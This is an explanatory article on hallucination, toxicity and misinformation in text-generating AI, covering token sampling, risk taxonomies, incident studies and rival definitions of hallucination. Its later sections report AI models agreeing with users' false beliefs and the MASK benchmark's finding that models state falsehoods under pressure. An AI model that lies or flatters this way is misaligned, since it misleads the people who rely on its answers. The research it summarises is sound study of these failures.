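# Hallucination, mass-produced toxicity and misinformation as risks of text-generating AI

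## How text-generating systems differ from earlier AI

Text-generating AI systems write prose, code or conversation in response to a written request, called a prompt. The best known is ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. *Safeguarding AI* (Barrett and Hendrix, 2023) puts its regular users at 100 million within two months. Each such system is built around a language model, a mathematical model of which words tend to follow which. Much of the criticism of these systems concerns hallucination, toxicity and misinformation. A hallucination is a plausible statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its sources. Toxicity is abusive, hateful, threatening or degrading text, and misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive. All three take the form of sentences, which much of the AI that companies and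 governments used before language models did not produce.

### Choosing from a fixed list

A spam filter returns one of two labels, a credit model returns a score, and a search engine returns an ordering of existing pages. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives the example of an image recogniser, which takes in the pixels of a picture and returns the class of the object. The OECD's 2019 definition of AI named only outputs of this sort, "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". In November 2023, member countries approved a revision that added the word "content" to cover systems that produce text, images or video (OECD, 2024).

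Errors are easy to count when the designer knows every possible output in advance. Suppose a bank tests a classifier (a program that sorts cases into classes) on 1,000 old loans whose outcomes the bank already knows.

| | Borrower defaulted | Borrower repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier predicted default | 70 (correct) | 90 (false positives) | 160 |
| Classifier predicted repayment | 30 (false negatives) | 810 (correct) | 840 |
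| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The classifier made 120 mistakes in 1,000 cases, an error rate of 12%. That rate is less informative than it looks, because approving everybody would have led to only 100 mistakes while letting every bad loan through. The bank therefore looks at the two kinds of mistake separately. The false positives are 10% of the people who repaid, and each would have been denied a loan they deserved. The false negatives are 30% of the people who defaulted, and they cost the bank money. Moving the cut-off score reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. People may disagree about the right balance, but they can agree on the counts, and every case is either a true or false positive or a true or false negative.

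### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens: short words, pieces of longer words, punctuation marks. From the text so far, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the slightly longer text, until it picks a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

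P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The OECD says that "content" is technically a subset of the older kinds of output, which is true of a single step of text generation. At each step, the software ranks the options on a fixed list, much as a search engine does. The difference is that it then feeds its choice back in as input and repeats the step.

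Sampling means picking a token at random. For example, a model with a vocabulary of three words might complete the prompt "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra at a probability of 0.6, Sydney at 0.3 and Melbourne at 0.1. Software that always takes the most likely word prints Canberra every time, while software that draws in proportion to the probabilities prints Sydney in about three runs out of ten, in an equally fluent sentence. A setting called temperature (T) changes the odds by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5 the three probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The software can also drop unlikely words before the draw, for instance by keeping just enough of the top words to reach a total probability of 0.9, which here removes Melbourne. None of these settings adds facts,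 so if the model had given Sydney the 0.6, software that always takes the most likely word would print the wrong city every time.

The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, a program runs through a very large body of text, predicts each next token, compares the prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the correct token slightly more probable. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes an early case, GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. The company trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To get pages of decent quality, the developers took those linked in posts on the forum Reddit that had at least three points from other users. This filter selected for pages that people found interesting, educational or funny,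 whether or not they were true.

Pretraining produces a base model, which will continue almost any text in the same style, whether scholarly or offensive. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good replies to instructions. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which, as Barrett and Hendrix explain, reviewers rate the model's output for accuracy, toxicity or other attributes and developers feed the ratings back into the system. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of an international expert assessment, reports that improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training. Post-training can make an abusive or invented continuation much less probable, but developers can't simply delete bad answers, because the model has no list of finished answers. They can add a separate filter that blocks finished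 text, but the filter is a classifier and also produces false positives and false negatives.

Many chatbots can also search the web before they answer. The software runs a query and adds text from the pages it finds to the user's prompt, and the model then continues from the combined text. The added text makes words that agree with it more likely, but the model can still depart from it. Researchers call a statement grounded if the documents given to the model, such as pages found by a search, support it. A statement based only on what the model learned in training is ungrounded, even if it is true. Searching also gives users something to check. In 2023, Google was testing AI summaries in its search engine with links to corroborating websites.

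### Deciding what to count

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a realistic round number, a system has 50,000²⁰, or roughly 10⁹⁴, possible answers of 20 tokens, about one sentence. The loan classifier has two. Nearly all of the 20-token answers are gibberish, but there are still far too many readable ones for anyone to write out and mark right or wrong beforehand. A tester can only collect some outputs and judge them afterwards, and an error rate has no meaning until the tester decides what to count.

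If a model writes a short biography that makes ten claims and one is false, the error rate is 10% when testers count claims but 100% when they count whole answers. Testers also have to decide whether a reply of "I don't know", which researchers call abstention, is a failure, a success or neither. The chance of seeing a bad reply also grows with repetition. If a certain prompt draws an abusive reply 2% of the time, the chance of at least one abusive reply in 25 independent tries is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. The 2% figure is the risk to a person who asks once, and the 40% figure is closer to what a company faces when it offers the model to many people.

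### Early failures, and a list of harms

Microsoft had this kind of problem before current language models existed. In March 2016 it released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to talk like a millennial and learn from its conversations. The Next Web's *Microsoft apologizes for its AI chatbot turned racist tweet machine* (2016) reports that users taught Tay racist and homophobic language in less than 24 hours, and that Microsoft then shut it down and apologised.

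OpenAI tried to limit these risks by releasing GPT-2 in stages. It announced the model in February 2019 but held back the full version, citing concern about "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It released a version with 124 million parameters first, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August, so that outsiders could study each before the next appeared. OpenAI reported that, in research by its partners at Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had selected the GPT-2 articles they saw. By then more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated the model. The full version came out on 5 November, the date of The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). OpenAI explained that readers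 found the largest model only marginally more credible than the one before it (6.91 against 6.72 on a ten-point scale) and that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This was a weak test of the original fear, because OpenAI could not be aware of all threats, as it acknowledged, and GPT-2, unlike the models of 2026, usually needed a few tries to produce a good passage.

The first widely used inventory of what could go wrong came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, listed 21 risks in six areas and marked each as already observed or only anticipated, while noting that several were neither new nor peculiar to language models. They grouped the risks partly by how they arise:

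| Area | How the harm arises | Example from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model accurately reflects unjust and abusive speech in its training text | Toxic language |
| Information hazards | The model reproduces or infers private or dangerous information | Leaks of private data |
| Misinformation harms | The model assigns high probability to false or misleading statements | Bad medical or legal information |
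| Malicious uses | A person sets out to do harm with the model | Cheaper disinformation campaigns |
| Human-computer interaction harms | People converse with the system and misjudge or mistakenly trust it | Overreliance on a human-like chatbot |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Widely used applications benefit some groups more than others | Lower job quality |

Weidinger and colleagues' classification of risks does not list hallucination by name; the nearest entry is "Disseminating false or misleading information". It separates misinformation from malicious use, which matters in practice because, they argue, the origin of a harm may point to the remedy. Better training, for example, will not remove a propagandist's motive. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, used a later version of the scheme as the starting point for its own classification, partly because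 that version was among the most cited. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) drew on Weidinger's work to sort 499 publicly reported incidents, and coded hallucination and malicious use as separate causes.

A year after the DeepMind list, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model for science whose training data included 48 million papers. Scientists found that it credited real researchers with papers that did not exist, according to Vice, and Michael Black of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems complained that its answers were wrong or biased "but sounded right and authoritative". Queries such as "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, probably because of an automated filter. Meta took the demo down after three days, on 17 November 2022. Willison (2023) quotes a member of the eight-person team admitting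 that they had released a base model "without checks", under four disclaimers about hallucination. The lack of post-training explains only part of the failure, because ChatGPT, which had gone through post-training, also gave confident false answers when it appeared two weeks later (VentureBeat, 2023). Hallucinations have since become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

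### The parts of an assessment

Meta's researchers had tested Galactica, with good results by the standards of the day. To measure toxicity, *Galactica* (2022) used 5,000 sentence openings from a test set called RealToxicityPrompts and had the model write 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each. A classifier called Perspective API then estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic. The researchers averaged these probabilities, grouped by how toxic the opening was, and Galactica scored substantially lower than the rival models.

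The largest Galactica model got 26% right on the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test of 817 questions on health, law, finance and other subjects. Two other large models, OPT and BLOOM, got 21% and 19%. In this form of the test, the model only has to favour the right answer among several that the testers supply. This treats a text generator as a classifier again, which makes errors easy to count but cannot show how often the model will invent a reference when a user asks for a whole article.

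To grade free text, testers need a person, a classifier or a judge model. A judge model is a second language model that marks the first model's answers, usually against a written marking scheme called a rubric. Judge models are cheap and consistent, but they make mistakes. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from a group of government-backed testing bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore tells testers to compare automated grades with human ones on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can draw testers towards whatever a machine scores easily, at the expense of what they wanted to know, and advises them to watch for saturated tests, on which leading models score so high that the results no longer separate them. These practices are not yet settled. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark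 Evaluations*, published in January 2026 by the American standards agency NIST, says that consistent methods "are only beginning to emerge".

Developers publish a model's test scores and describe its safeguards in a report called a system card. GPT-2 came with an earlier kind of report, a model card, meant to give people a sense of the model's known problems. The developer writes the card and chooses which tests to include. For GPT-2's card, OpenAI tested the model for some gender, race and religious biases but acknowledged that the tests were not comprehensive.

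## Which of these risks are new, and which are old risks made larger

People got facts wrong, insulted each other and spread lies long before computers, and Weidinger and colleagues conceded as much about several of the risks on their list. Those who argue that text-generating AI still adds something new make five claims. They say that nobody can list the system's possible errors in advance, that fluent prose is no longer a sign that the writer knows the subject, and that producing one more text costs almost nothing. They also say that one model repeats the same errors to millions of people, whereas human errors vary, and that a general-purpose system has no fixed setting in which to test it. A sceptic can counter each claim by pointing to something older, such as spam, propaganda, search engines or recommendation systems (programs that choose which posts or videos a person sees).

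### Errors that nobody can list

In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), Penn State media researcher S. Shyam Sundar says that for the first time a machine can hold a conversation "that has not been predicted by a programmer". The description is right, but "first" is a little strong, since nobody at Microsoft scripted the racist tweets its chatbot Tay posted in 2016.

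Search engines weaken the claim, because no employee of a search company has read the billions of pages its engine might return, so nobody can list those errors either. But each page existed before the query and has an author and an address, and the company can remove it or push it down the results for everyone. A chatbot may produce a false sentence only when a user asks a question, and the sentence may disappear when the user closes the window. Human writing is open-ended too. A newspaper can't list next year's mistakes, so it relies on editors, corrections and the threat of libel suits. Open-ended error is therefore new for software, although people who employ writers have long dealt with it.

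An audit of health answers from five chatbots gives some idea of how much the open format matters. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* describes closed questions that often had one correct answer and open-ended questions that typically called for a list. The researchers called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay reader to ineffective treatment or to harm. Machine Learning for Science (2026) reports that 32% of the open-ended answers were highly problematic, against 7% of the closed ones. The researchers wrote the questions to strain the models, so neither figure is an everyday error rate.

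The gap between the two figures is more useful, but most of it could arise because answers to open questions are longer and give the model more chances to be wrong. If each item in a list of five has the 7% failure rate of a closed answer, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in the list is 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%.

### Fluency without knowledge

Good prose used to be weak evidence that a writer knew the subject, because people who learned to write well about kidney disease usually learned something about kidneys too. Suppose that half the people who write on a medical subject understand it, and that 90% of those who understand it write fluently, compared with 30% of the rest. The writer of a fluent text then has a 75% chance of understanding the subject (0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15)). Once everyone can get fluent text from a model, that chance drops to 50%, and fluency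 no longer helps readers judge who does.

According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, communication scientists there found that users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. Eloquence apparently made up for the errors, but it is unclear whether users missed them or noticed and forgave them.

The Penn State experiment, by Maggie Liao and Sundar, looked at one possible mechanism. People tend to assume that machines lack human intuition and judgement. McVerry reports that a more conversational chatbot weakened that assumption, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Tools for verifying answers made users more sceptical, but they help only people who use them. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found in *The Decision to Verify* that some users always fact-check a chatbot's answers and others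 never do, and that a warm tone made users more likely to agree with incorrect answers.

A warm style can even accompany less accurate answers. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that models trained to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as giving medical advice and correcting conspiracy claims. They were also around 40% more likely to agree with a user's incorrect belief. Accuracy fell most when users expressed sadness or other emotions.

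Quacks and salesmen also misled people with eloquence, so the risk from persuasive style is old. The experiments confirm that style misleads people, but they don't show whether chatbots make this risk larger, because their reported comparisons are between chatbots and not with a persuasive human. The philosopher Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the strategies people use to judge familiar sources and concludes that chatbots still pose a novel challenge. One reason to agree is that a patient can ask where a doctor trained or what a salesman stands to gain, but these questions help little with a single chatbot answer, because the same system produces true and false sentences in the same voice. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article on hallucination, warns that users may nevertheless assume AI-generated content works like a traditional information source.

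### The cost of one more text

Anyone who produces n texts pays a fixed cost F to get started and a further cost c for each text, so the average cost per text is F/n + c. With human writers, c is mostly wages. To use illustrative prices, if an article costs $20 in wages, 10,000 articles cost $200,000, but if a model writes each one for a cent, they cost $100. The time needed to read the articles does not fall by the same proportion. An editor who needs three minutes to reject an article needs 500 hours to reject 10,000.

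Spammers could already send extra copies of a message for almost nothing, but the copies were so similar that a filter that recognised one could block the rest. With a language model, they can also produce different messages for almost nothing, and each can be tailored to the recipient's language, job and worries. Propaganda offices have always been able to hire people to write tailored messages, but their budgets limited how many they could produce.

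Li and colleagues cite the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that the bottleneck for misinformation is distribution rather than writing. If they are right, making text easier to produce matters little. A million articles on a site without visitors mislead nobody, and the recommendation systems that decide what reaches an audience are older than ChatGPT. Li and colleagues reply that generative AI can still change online misinformation, though more gradually than people first feared. They point to an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that set off a dip in the US stock market. But that was a single picture, and it did its damage because people shared it, so it supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument at least as well.

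Their study contains a better example of harm from sheer volume. Several magazines received so many poor AI-written submissions that editors closed their online portals. Li and colleagues found no name for this harm in earlier lists, so they called it "overburdening ecosystems". It accounts for 26 of their incidents. The harm was the hours editors spent sorting submissions, and it did not depend on their believing anything false. The text was also easy to distribute, because anyone can send text through a submissions portal or a job-application form. This example does not show whether extra volume also changes what the public believes.

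### One model, millions of users

The expected number of false answers is the error rate times the number of answers. At one false answer in 1,000, a billion answers contain a million false ones:

0.001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,000

A person who asks that same model ten questions has about a 1% chance of getting a false answer. As models improve, that chance can fall while the total number of false answers rises. If the developer cuts the error rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 while use grows to 20 billion answers, the total doubles to two million.

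The number of false answers a model gives measures added harm only after subtracting the false answers people would have got from the sources it replaced. Suppose a model gives a million false answers to a billion questions. If people's previous sources were wrong once in 100 times, those sources would have given ten million false answers to the same questions.

Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, describes a comparison of chatbots and search engines by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. They used queries based on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, and avoided repeating them uncritically more often than the search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results fared worse. For this kind of falsehood, moving from a search engine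 to a chatbot may reduce the number of false answers. The test did not cover errors that chatbots generate on their own.

The total also hides how errors cluster. Imagine 1,000 people who each put the same question to a different adviser, and suppose that each adviser has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. About ten people get a wrong answer, and very rarely more than 20. Now let all 1,000 ask one model, which has a 1% chance of having learned the wrong answer and tells everyone the same thing. The average is still ten. But 99 times out of 100 nobody gets a wrong answer, and once in 100 times everybody does. Statisticians call such errors correlated. For N people, an error probability p and a correlation ρ between any two people's errors, the variance of the number of wrong answers is

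N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) ρ]

With N = 1,000 and p = 0.01, the standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) is about 3 when ρ = 0 and about 100 when ρ = 1.

Correlated errors also make second opinions less useful. On a yes-or-no question, three independent advisers who are each wrong 10% of the time give a wrong majority only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If all three instead repeat the same answer from a model that is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is also wrong 10% of the time. Real systems fall somewhere between these cases, because a model's answers vary with sampling and different models don't share every mistake. Yazan and colleagues found that consulting additional AI sources predicted higher accuracy. This could be because the sources' errors are partly independent or, more simply, because careful people consult more sources.

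Mass-produced identical errors are not new. A misprint in a textbook reaches every pupil who uses the book, and a fault in a recommendation system can reach everyone on the platform. Chatbot errors are less visible. A critic can find the misprint and the publisher can correct it, but chatbot answers are private and vary in wording, so a user cannot easily learn that thousands of others got the same falsehood. Centralisation lets a developer who finds a fault repair it for all users, which nobody can do for a thousand mistaken doctors. It also means that one bad training decision, such as making a model warmer without checking its accuracy, would reach every user.

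### No fixed setting for a test

Unlike a bank's loan classifier, which processes only loan applications, a chatbot may help with homework, a contract and a bereavement within the same hour. Its overall error rate therefore depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model is wrong 0.5% of the time on settled science and 10% of the time on local law. If 90% of its questions are about science and the rest are about local law, the overall rate is 1.45%. If the questions are split equally, the rate is 5.25%, although the model is the same.

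Chatbots' error rates vary by topic. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites one study in which ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its academic references on scientific topics with a broad consensus, far below the rates in earlier research. Machine Learning for Science reports that about a quarter of the answers on vaccines and cancer in the health audit were problematic, and that the chatbots did worst on nutrition and athletic performance, where rigorous evidence is thinner and online advice conflicts.

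The claim that language models are new because they take any question on any subject is the weakest of the five claims to novelty, since search engines do the same. A company that uses a language model for one job, such as answering customers' questions about parcels, can still test it in that setting. A narrow job doesn't prevent hallucination. Whisper, OpenAI's speech-transcription system, fabricated content in transcripts of medical conversations, but a transcript can at least be checked against the recording.

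Reports of real incidents also provide little support for the claim. Li and colleagues blamed a developer's failure to anticipate a plausible use in only six of 499 cases. That number may be too low, because news reports seldom reveal what a developer anticipated.

### NIST's "unique to or exacerbated by"

The best-known official list of these risks does not separate new risks from old ones that have grown. It appears in NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), a companion to the agency's general, voluntary framework for managing AI risk. NIST released the profile on 26 July 2024, according to its *Executive Order Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. TLDR Responsible AI's *NIST AI 600 1 GAI Risk Management Framework* summarises the profile as defining 12 risks "unique to or exacerbated by" generative AI.

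| Risk | Closest categories in the NIST profile |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | Confabulation |
| Toxicity | Dangerous, violent or hateful content; in part, obscene or degrading content |
| Misinformation | Information integrity |

Two further categories concern the causes discussed above. "Harmful bias and homogenization" includes outputs becoming too alike, and "human-AI configuration" includes people relying too much on a system. NIST changed some categories between the draft and the final list. Hogan Lovells' *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*, a law firm's note on the draft, describes a single risk covering both hate speech and toxic, denigrating and stereotyping content. The final list groups hateful content with dangerous and violent content and puts bias in a separate category.

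NIST wrote the profile in response to an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation from the parent framework. Neither step by itself changed the text of the profile.

### What 499 incidents show

Li and colleagues took their cases from two public collections of news about AI failures, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and kept only those in which generative AI was at fault. Two researchers read each case and recorded the type of output, up to two harms, up to two groups harmed, and every cause that applied.

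| What the researchers recorded | Incidents | Share of 499 |
|---|---|---|
| System produced text | 219 | 44% |
| Cause: malicious use | 198 | 40% |
| Cause: hallucination | 56 | 11% |
| Harm: misinformation | 84 | 17% |
| Harm: toxic content | 48 | 10% |

Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subject of a deepfake (a fabricated picture, video or recording of a real person). Hallucination was the cause that most often accompanied harm to users. It rarely caused harm in court by itself. When legal filings cited invented cases, the researchers also recorded "improper use", because somebody had filed the text without checking it.

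Malicious use was the leading cause for every type of output except text, where hallucination was prevalent. The table has over three times as many cases of malicious use as of hallucination, but the malicious cases largely involved deepfakes, so that ratio can't be applied to text.

An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues covered 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds and found nearly the reverse pattern. Most harms were not malicious, and the vast majority of incidents harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to a real difference between generative and traditional AI. Some of it may come from the studies' methods, since Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify their incidents and Li and colleagues classified theirs by hand.

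The figures are a decent guide to the kinds of harm that occur, but a poor guide to how often they occur. Neither collection is a random sample. Journalists like to cover deepfakes, while an employee who pastes a chatbot's mistake into a report is unlikely to submit the incident to a database. Both of Li and colleagues' sources define an incident as a single event, which leaves out damage that builds up over years. When a report did not establish whether harm had occurred, the researchers assumed it had. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they assumed that the decision was wrong.

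### A verdict on each risk

Hallucination has the strongest claim to be new. People have always made confident errors, but earlier software did not make up well-written falsehoods to fit one person's question without anyone intending it to. The risk is greater because fluent writing is no longer a sign of reliability and because the errors are correlated. The NPR comparison with search engines suggests that a new risk is not necessarily worse than the one it replaced.

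Toxicity is an old risk. People wrote the abuse that models learned from, and they still write plenty without AI. Text generators can produce varied abuse with little effort, which makes filtering harder, and a company's own product can now abuse a customer. The incident data give less reason to call toxicity a new kind of harm than they do for hallucination or misinformation.

Deliberate misinformation, or disinformation, is an old risk. Text-generating AI makes it cheaper to produce, but that matters only to the extent that production costs were limiting propagandists. Accidental misinformation now has a new source, because users who believe a hallucination and pass it on spread misinformation without anyone having intended to deceive.

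## What counts as a hallucination

Researchers disagree about whether "hallucination" should mean a false statement, an unsupported one or either. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the word to computer vision, where it meant deliberately filling in plausible detail in a blurred or damaged picture. In work on text it came to mean an error, by analogy with a person who perceives something that is not there.

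### Contradicting a text or going beyond it

The early definitions come from translation and summarising, where a reader can compare the output with the source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) classed any part of a summary as hallucinated if the document does not support it, directly or by inference. They called a hallucination intrinsic if it misuses material from the document and extrinsic if it adds material from outside it.

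One of their examples is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A summarising system called him a "former London mayoral candidate". This hallucination is intrinsic because the system combined terms from the article into a claim the article does not confirm. Another system wrote of the "2016" election. The year is correct, but it is an extrinsic hallucination because the article never gives it. The BBC journalist's own one-line summary also included "2016", so it too contains a hallucination by this definition. Maynez and colleagues called such true additions "factual hallucinations" and accepted them where they improved the summary. However, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations from the systems of 2020, which were far weaker than today's, were wrong.

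Ji and colleagues kept the two names but changed the definitions, so that an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one is a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. If the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. The BBC article doesn't rule out an earlier run for mayor by Goldsmith, so "former London mayoral candidate" changes from intrinsic to extrinsic. Comparing rates of intrinsic hallucination between studies therefore requires checking which definition each study used.

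A definition tied to the source can also, oddly, count accurate text as a hallucination. When a model recites a real person's phone number from its training text, Ji and colleagues call that a hallucination because the number is not in the source, even though the harm comes from the number being correct.

### False about the world

Most chatbot users ask a question without supplying a document, so there is no source to compare the answer with. Many researchers therefore began to use "hallucination" for factual errors in general. NIST's Generative AI Profile uses a similarly broad term, "confabulation", which in psychology means false memories that a person sincerely reports. In the profile, the term covers false content that a system presents with confidence, and output that departs from the prompt or contradicts what the system wrote earlier.

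This breadth suits an agency concerned with harm, since a wrong dose can hurt a patient even if the error came from an old textbook. It is less useful to a developer who wants to fix the error. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object that a broad definition groups together failures with different remedies. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023, and after the 2024 Paris Games a user asks where the latest Summer Olympics took place. The model answers Tokyo, which was correct when its data ended. Training the model to abstain more often would not give it the right answer, but a web search would.

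### Not grounded in the prompt or the training data

Bang and colleagues therefore separate hallucination from factuality, which is correctness about the world. They define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the prompt or the training data, so the Tokyo answer is a factual error but not a hallucination. But if a document in the prompt places the 2024 Games in Cape Town and the user asks where the document puts them, "Paris" is a hallucination, even though it is true.

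In the narrow sense, a statement is grounded only if the documents in the prompt support it. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider sense, in which support from the model's learned knowledge also counts. A statement with neither kind of support is a hallucination.

However, outsiders can rarely inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues therefore build questions from Wikipedia, assuming that developers trained on it. Fan and colleagues point out that the model may have learned something different from another source, so a conflict with Wikipedia does not prove a conflict with the training data. They instead require the model to cite its sources, then check that each source exists and supports the claim. One answer cited a real paper about SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, for the claim that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. According to that paper,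 the test requires answers that do not change over time. This check is practical, but it measures support in the cited source, which is not quite what the definition describes. A model that learned a fact correctly but cites the wrong paper for it would fail.

Jung and Gonen (2026) avoid the problem in *PHANTOMBENCH* by asking only about things that do not exist. They generated more than 60,000 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and threw out any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any information about a non-existent thing is then a hallucination by definition, and the test counts every reply that does not abstain as one. This rule is strict, because a model that sensibly worked out what a term would mean could still fail. For example, "levamisole dermatitis", another term on the list, joins the name of a real drug to the word for skin inflammation.

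### A definition with a stated reference world

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) try to fit all of these into one scheme. Their opening example is a prompt that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the prompt, while one who tests general knowledge might call it correct.

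Liu and colleagues want the tester to settle such disputes in advance by stating a reference world W (whatever counts as true for the task, such as a document, a database or the current web page), a view V (the part of W that the model can see) and a conflict policy P (which source wins when two disagree). A truth function T then marks each claim c in the answer y to a prompt x as true, false or unknown:

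y hallucinates ⇔ T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in y

The Holmes reply is a hallucination if the policy ranks the passage above the real world, but not if it ranks the real world first. The scheme also covers agents, which are models that carry out tasks by clicking, typing or running programs. Suppose a user tells an agent to press "Submit" on a payment page that has only a "Confirm Payment" button and a cancel button. If the agent says it is clicking "Submit", it has hallucinated a button, but if it describes the buttons correctly and then presses the wrong one, it has made a planning error.

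The definition matches older ones less closely than the title suggests. It does not count claims marked "unknown" as hallucinations, but Ji and colleagues' extrinsic hallucinations are claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. To count them, a tester would have to treat the source as complete, so that anything it leaves out is false. Liu and colleagues also concede that questions about the world at large have no complete reference world. For these, a tester has to use a substitute, such as a copy of Wikipedia from a given date.

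Other researchers see hallucination mainly as a failure of calibration, in which a model answers when it should express doubt. Liu and colleagues reply that an agent that fails to detect a button on a page can avoid false statements by admitting uncertainty, but it still cannot finish the task. That is a good reason to care about more than hallucination, but it does not show that the cautious agent hallucinated. For now, some researchers report several definitions side by side. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), for example, combines a test of errors against a supplied text with three tests based on training data.

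### Common falsehoods, bad sums and agreement

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses questions written to draw out "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a model is likely to give because people often write them. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis and that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Such answers are hallucinations if the word means any confident falsehood, but not if it means a statement without grounding, because the training text contains plenty of support for them.

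GPT-3 also gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123. The correct answer is 152,643. The model made this error because it had not learned to multiply, not because it was repeating a popular belief. Lin and colleagues expected larger models to do better at arithmetic but worse on superstitions, because larger models would imitate people more closely. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, but even larger models later reversed that trend. Bang and colleagues now consider TruthfulQA saturated and report that some of its reference answers are wrong.

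The test also shows why truthfulness alone is a poor goal. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness. They therefore also recorded whether answers were informative. The best model was truthful on 58% of questions, but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A person with internet access was truthful on 94% and both truthful and informative on 87%.

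Fan and colleagues do not count faulty reasoning, such as 1 + 1 = 3, as hallucination. The two can need different fixes, though a user who needs the sum may not care about the distinction. A calculator will prevent the wrong sum, for example, but not an invented court case.

Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, is harder to separate from hallucination. A model that repeats a user's false claim is faithful to the prompt, so the error may not count as a hallucination under a definition based only on the given text. One way to find the cause is to ask the question again without the user's opinion. If the answer is then correct, the opinion probably caused the error.

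### Lying, and the MASK test

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, use a similar comparison to detect lies. They define lying as making a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, intending the listener to accept it as true. Whether a model has beliefs in the human sense is disputed, so they treat as its belief the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to deceive.

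Each of the test's 1,500 examples has a pressure prompt, such as a request for a press statement that would look better with a false figure. The testers also ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. A judge model extracts the position taken in each reply, and a program compares them. The model lied if its position under pressure differs from the belief shown in its other answers, and it was inaccurate if that belief differs from the truth. A model that sincerely repeats its own mistake is therefore inaccurate but honest. If the neutral answers disagree with each other, as guesses probably would, the testers record no belief and no lie.

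Ren and colleagues tested 30 models in early 2025, and none of those they show was openly honest in more than 46% of examples. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). If lies were only mistakes, honesty should have improved along with accuracy. The study's main weakness is that it builds intent into the scenarios and does not check it separately. For example, a user who asks for a misleading press statement and gets one has not been deceived, though the statement's readers may be.

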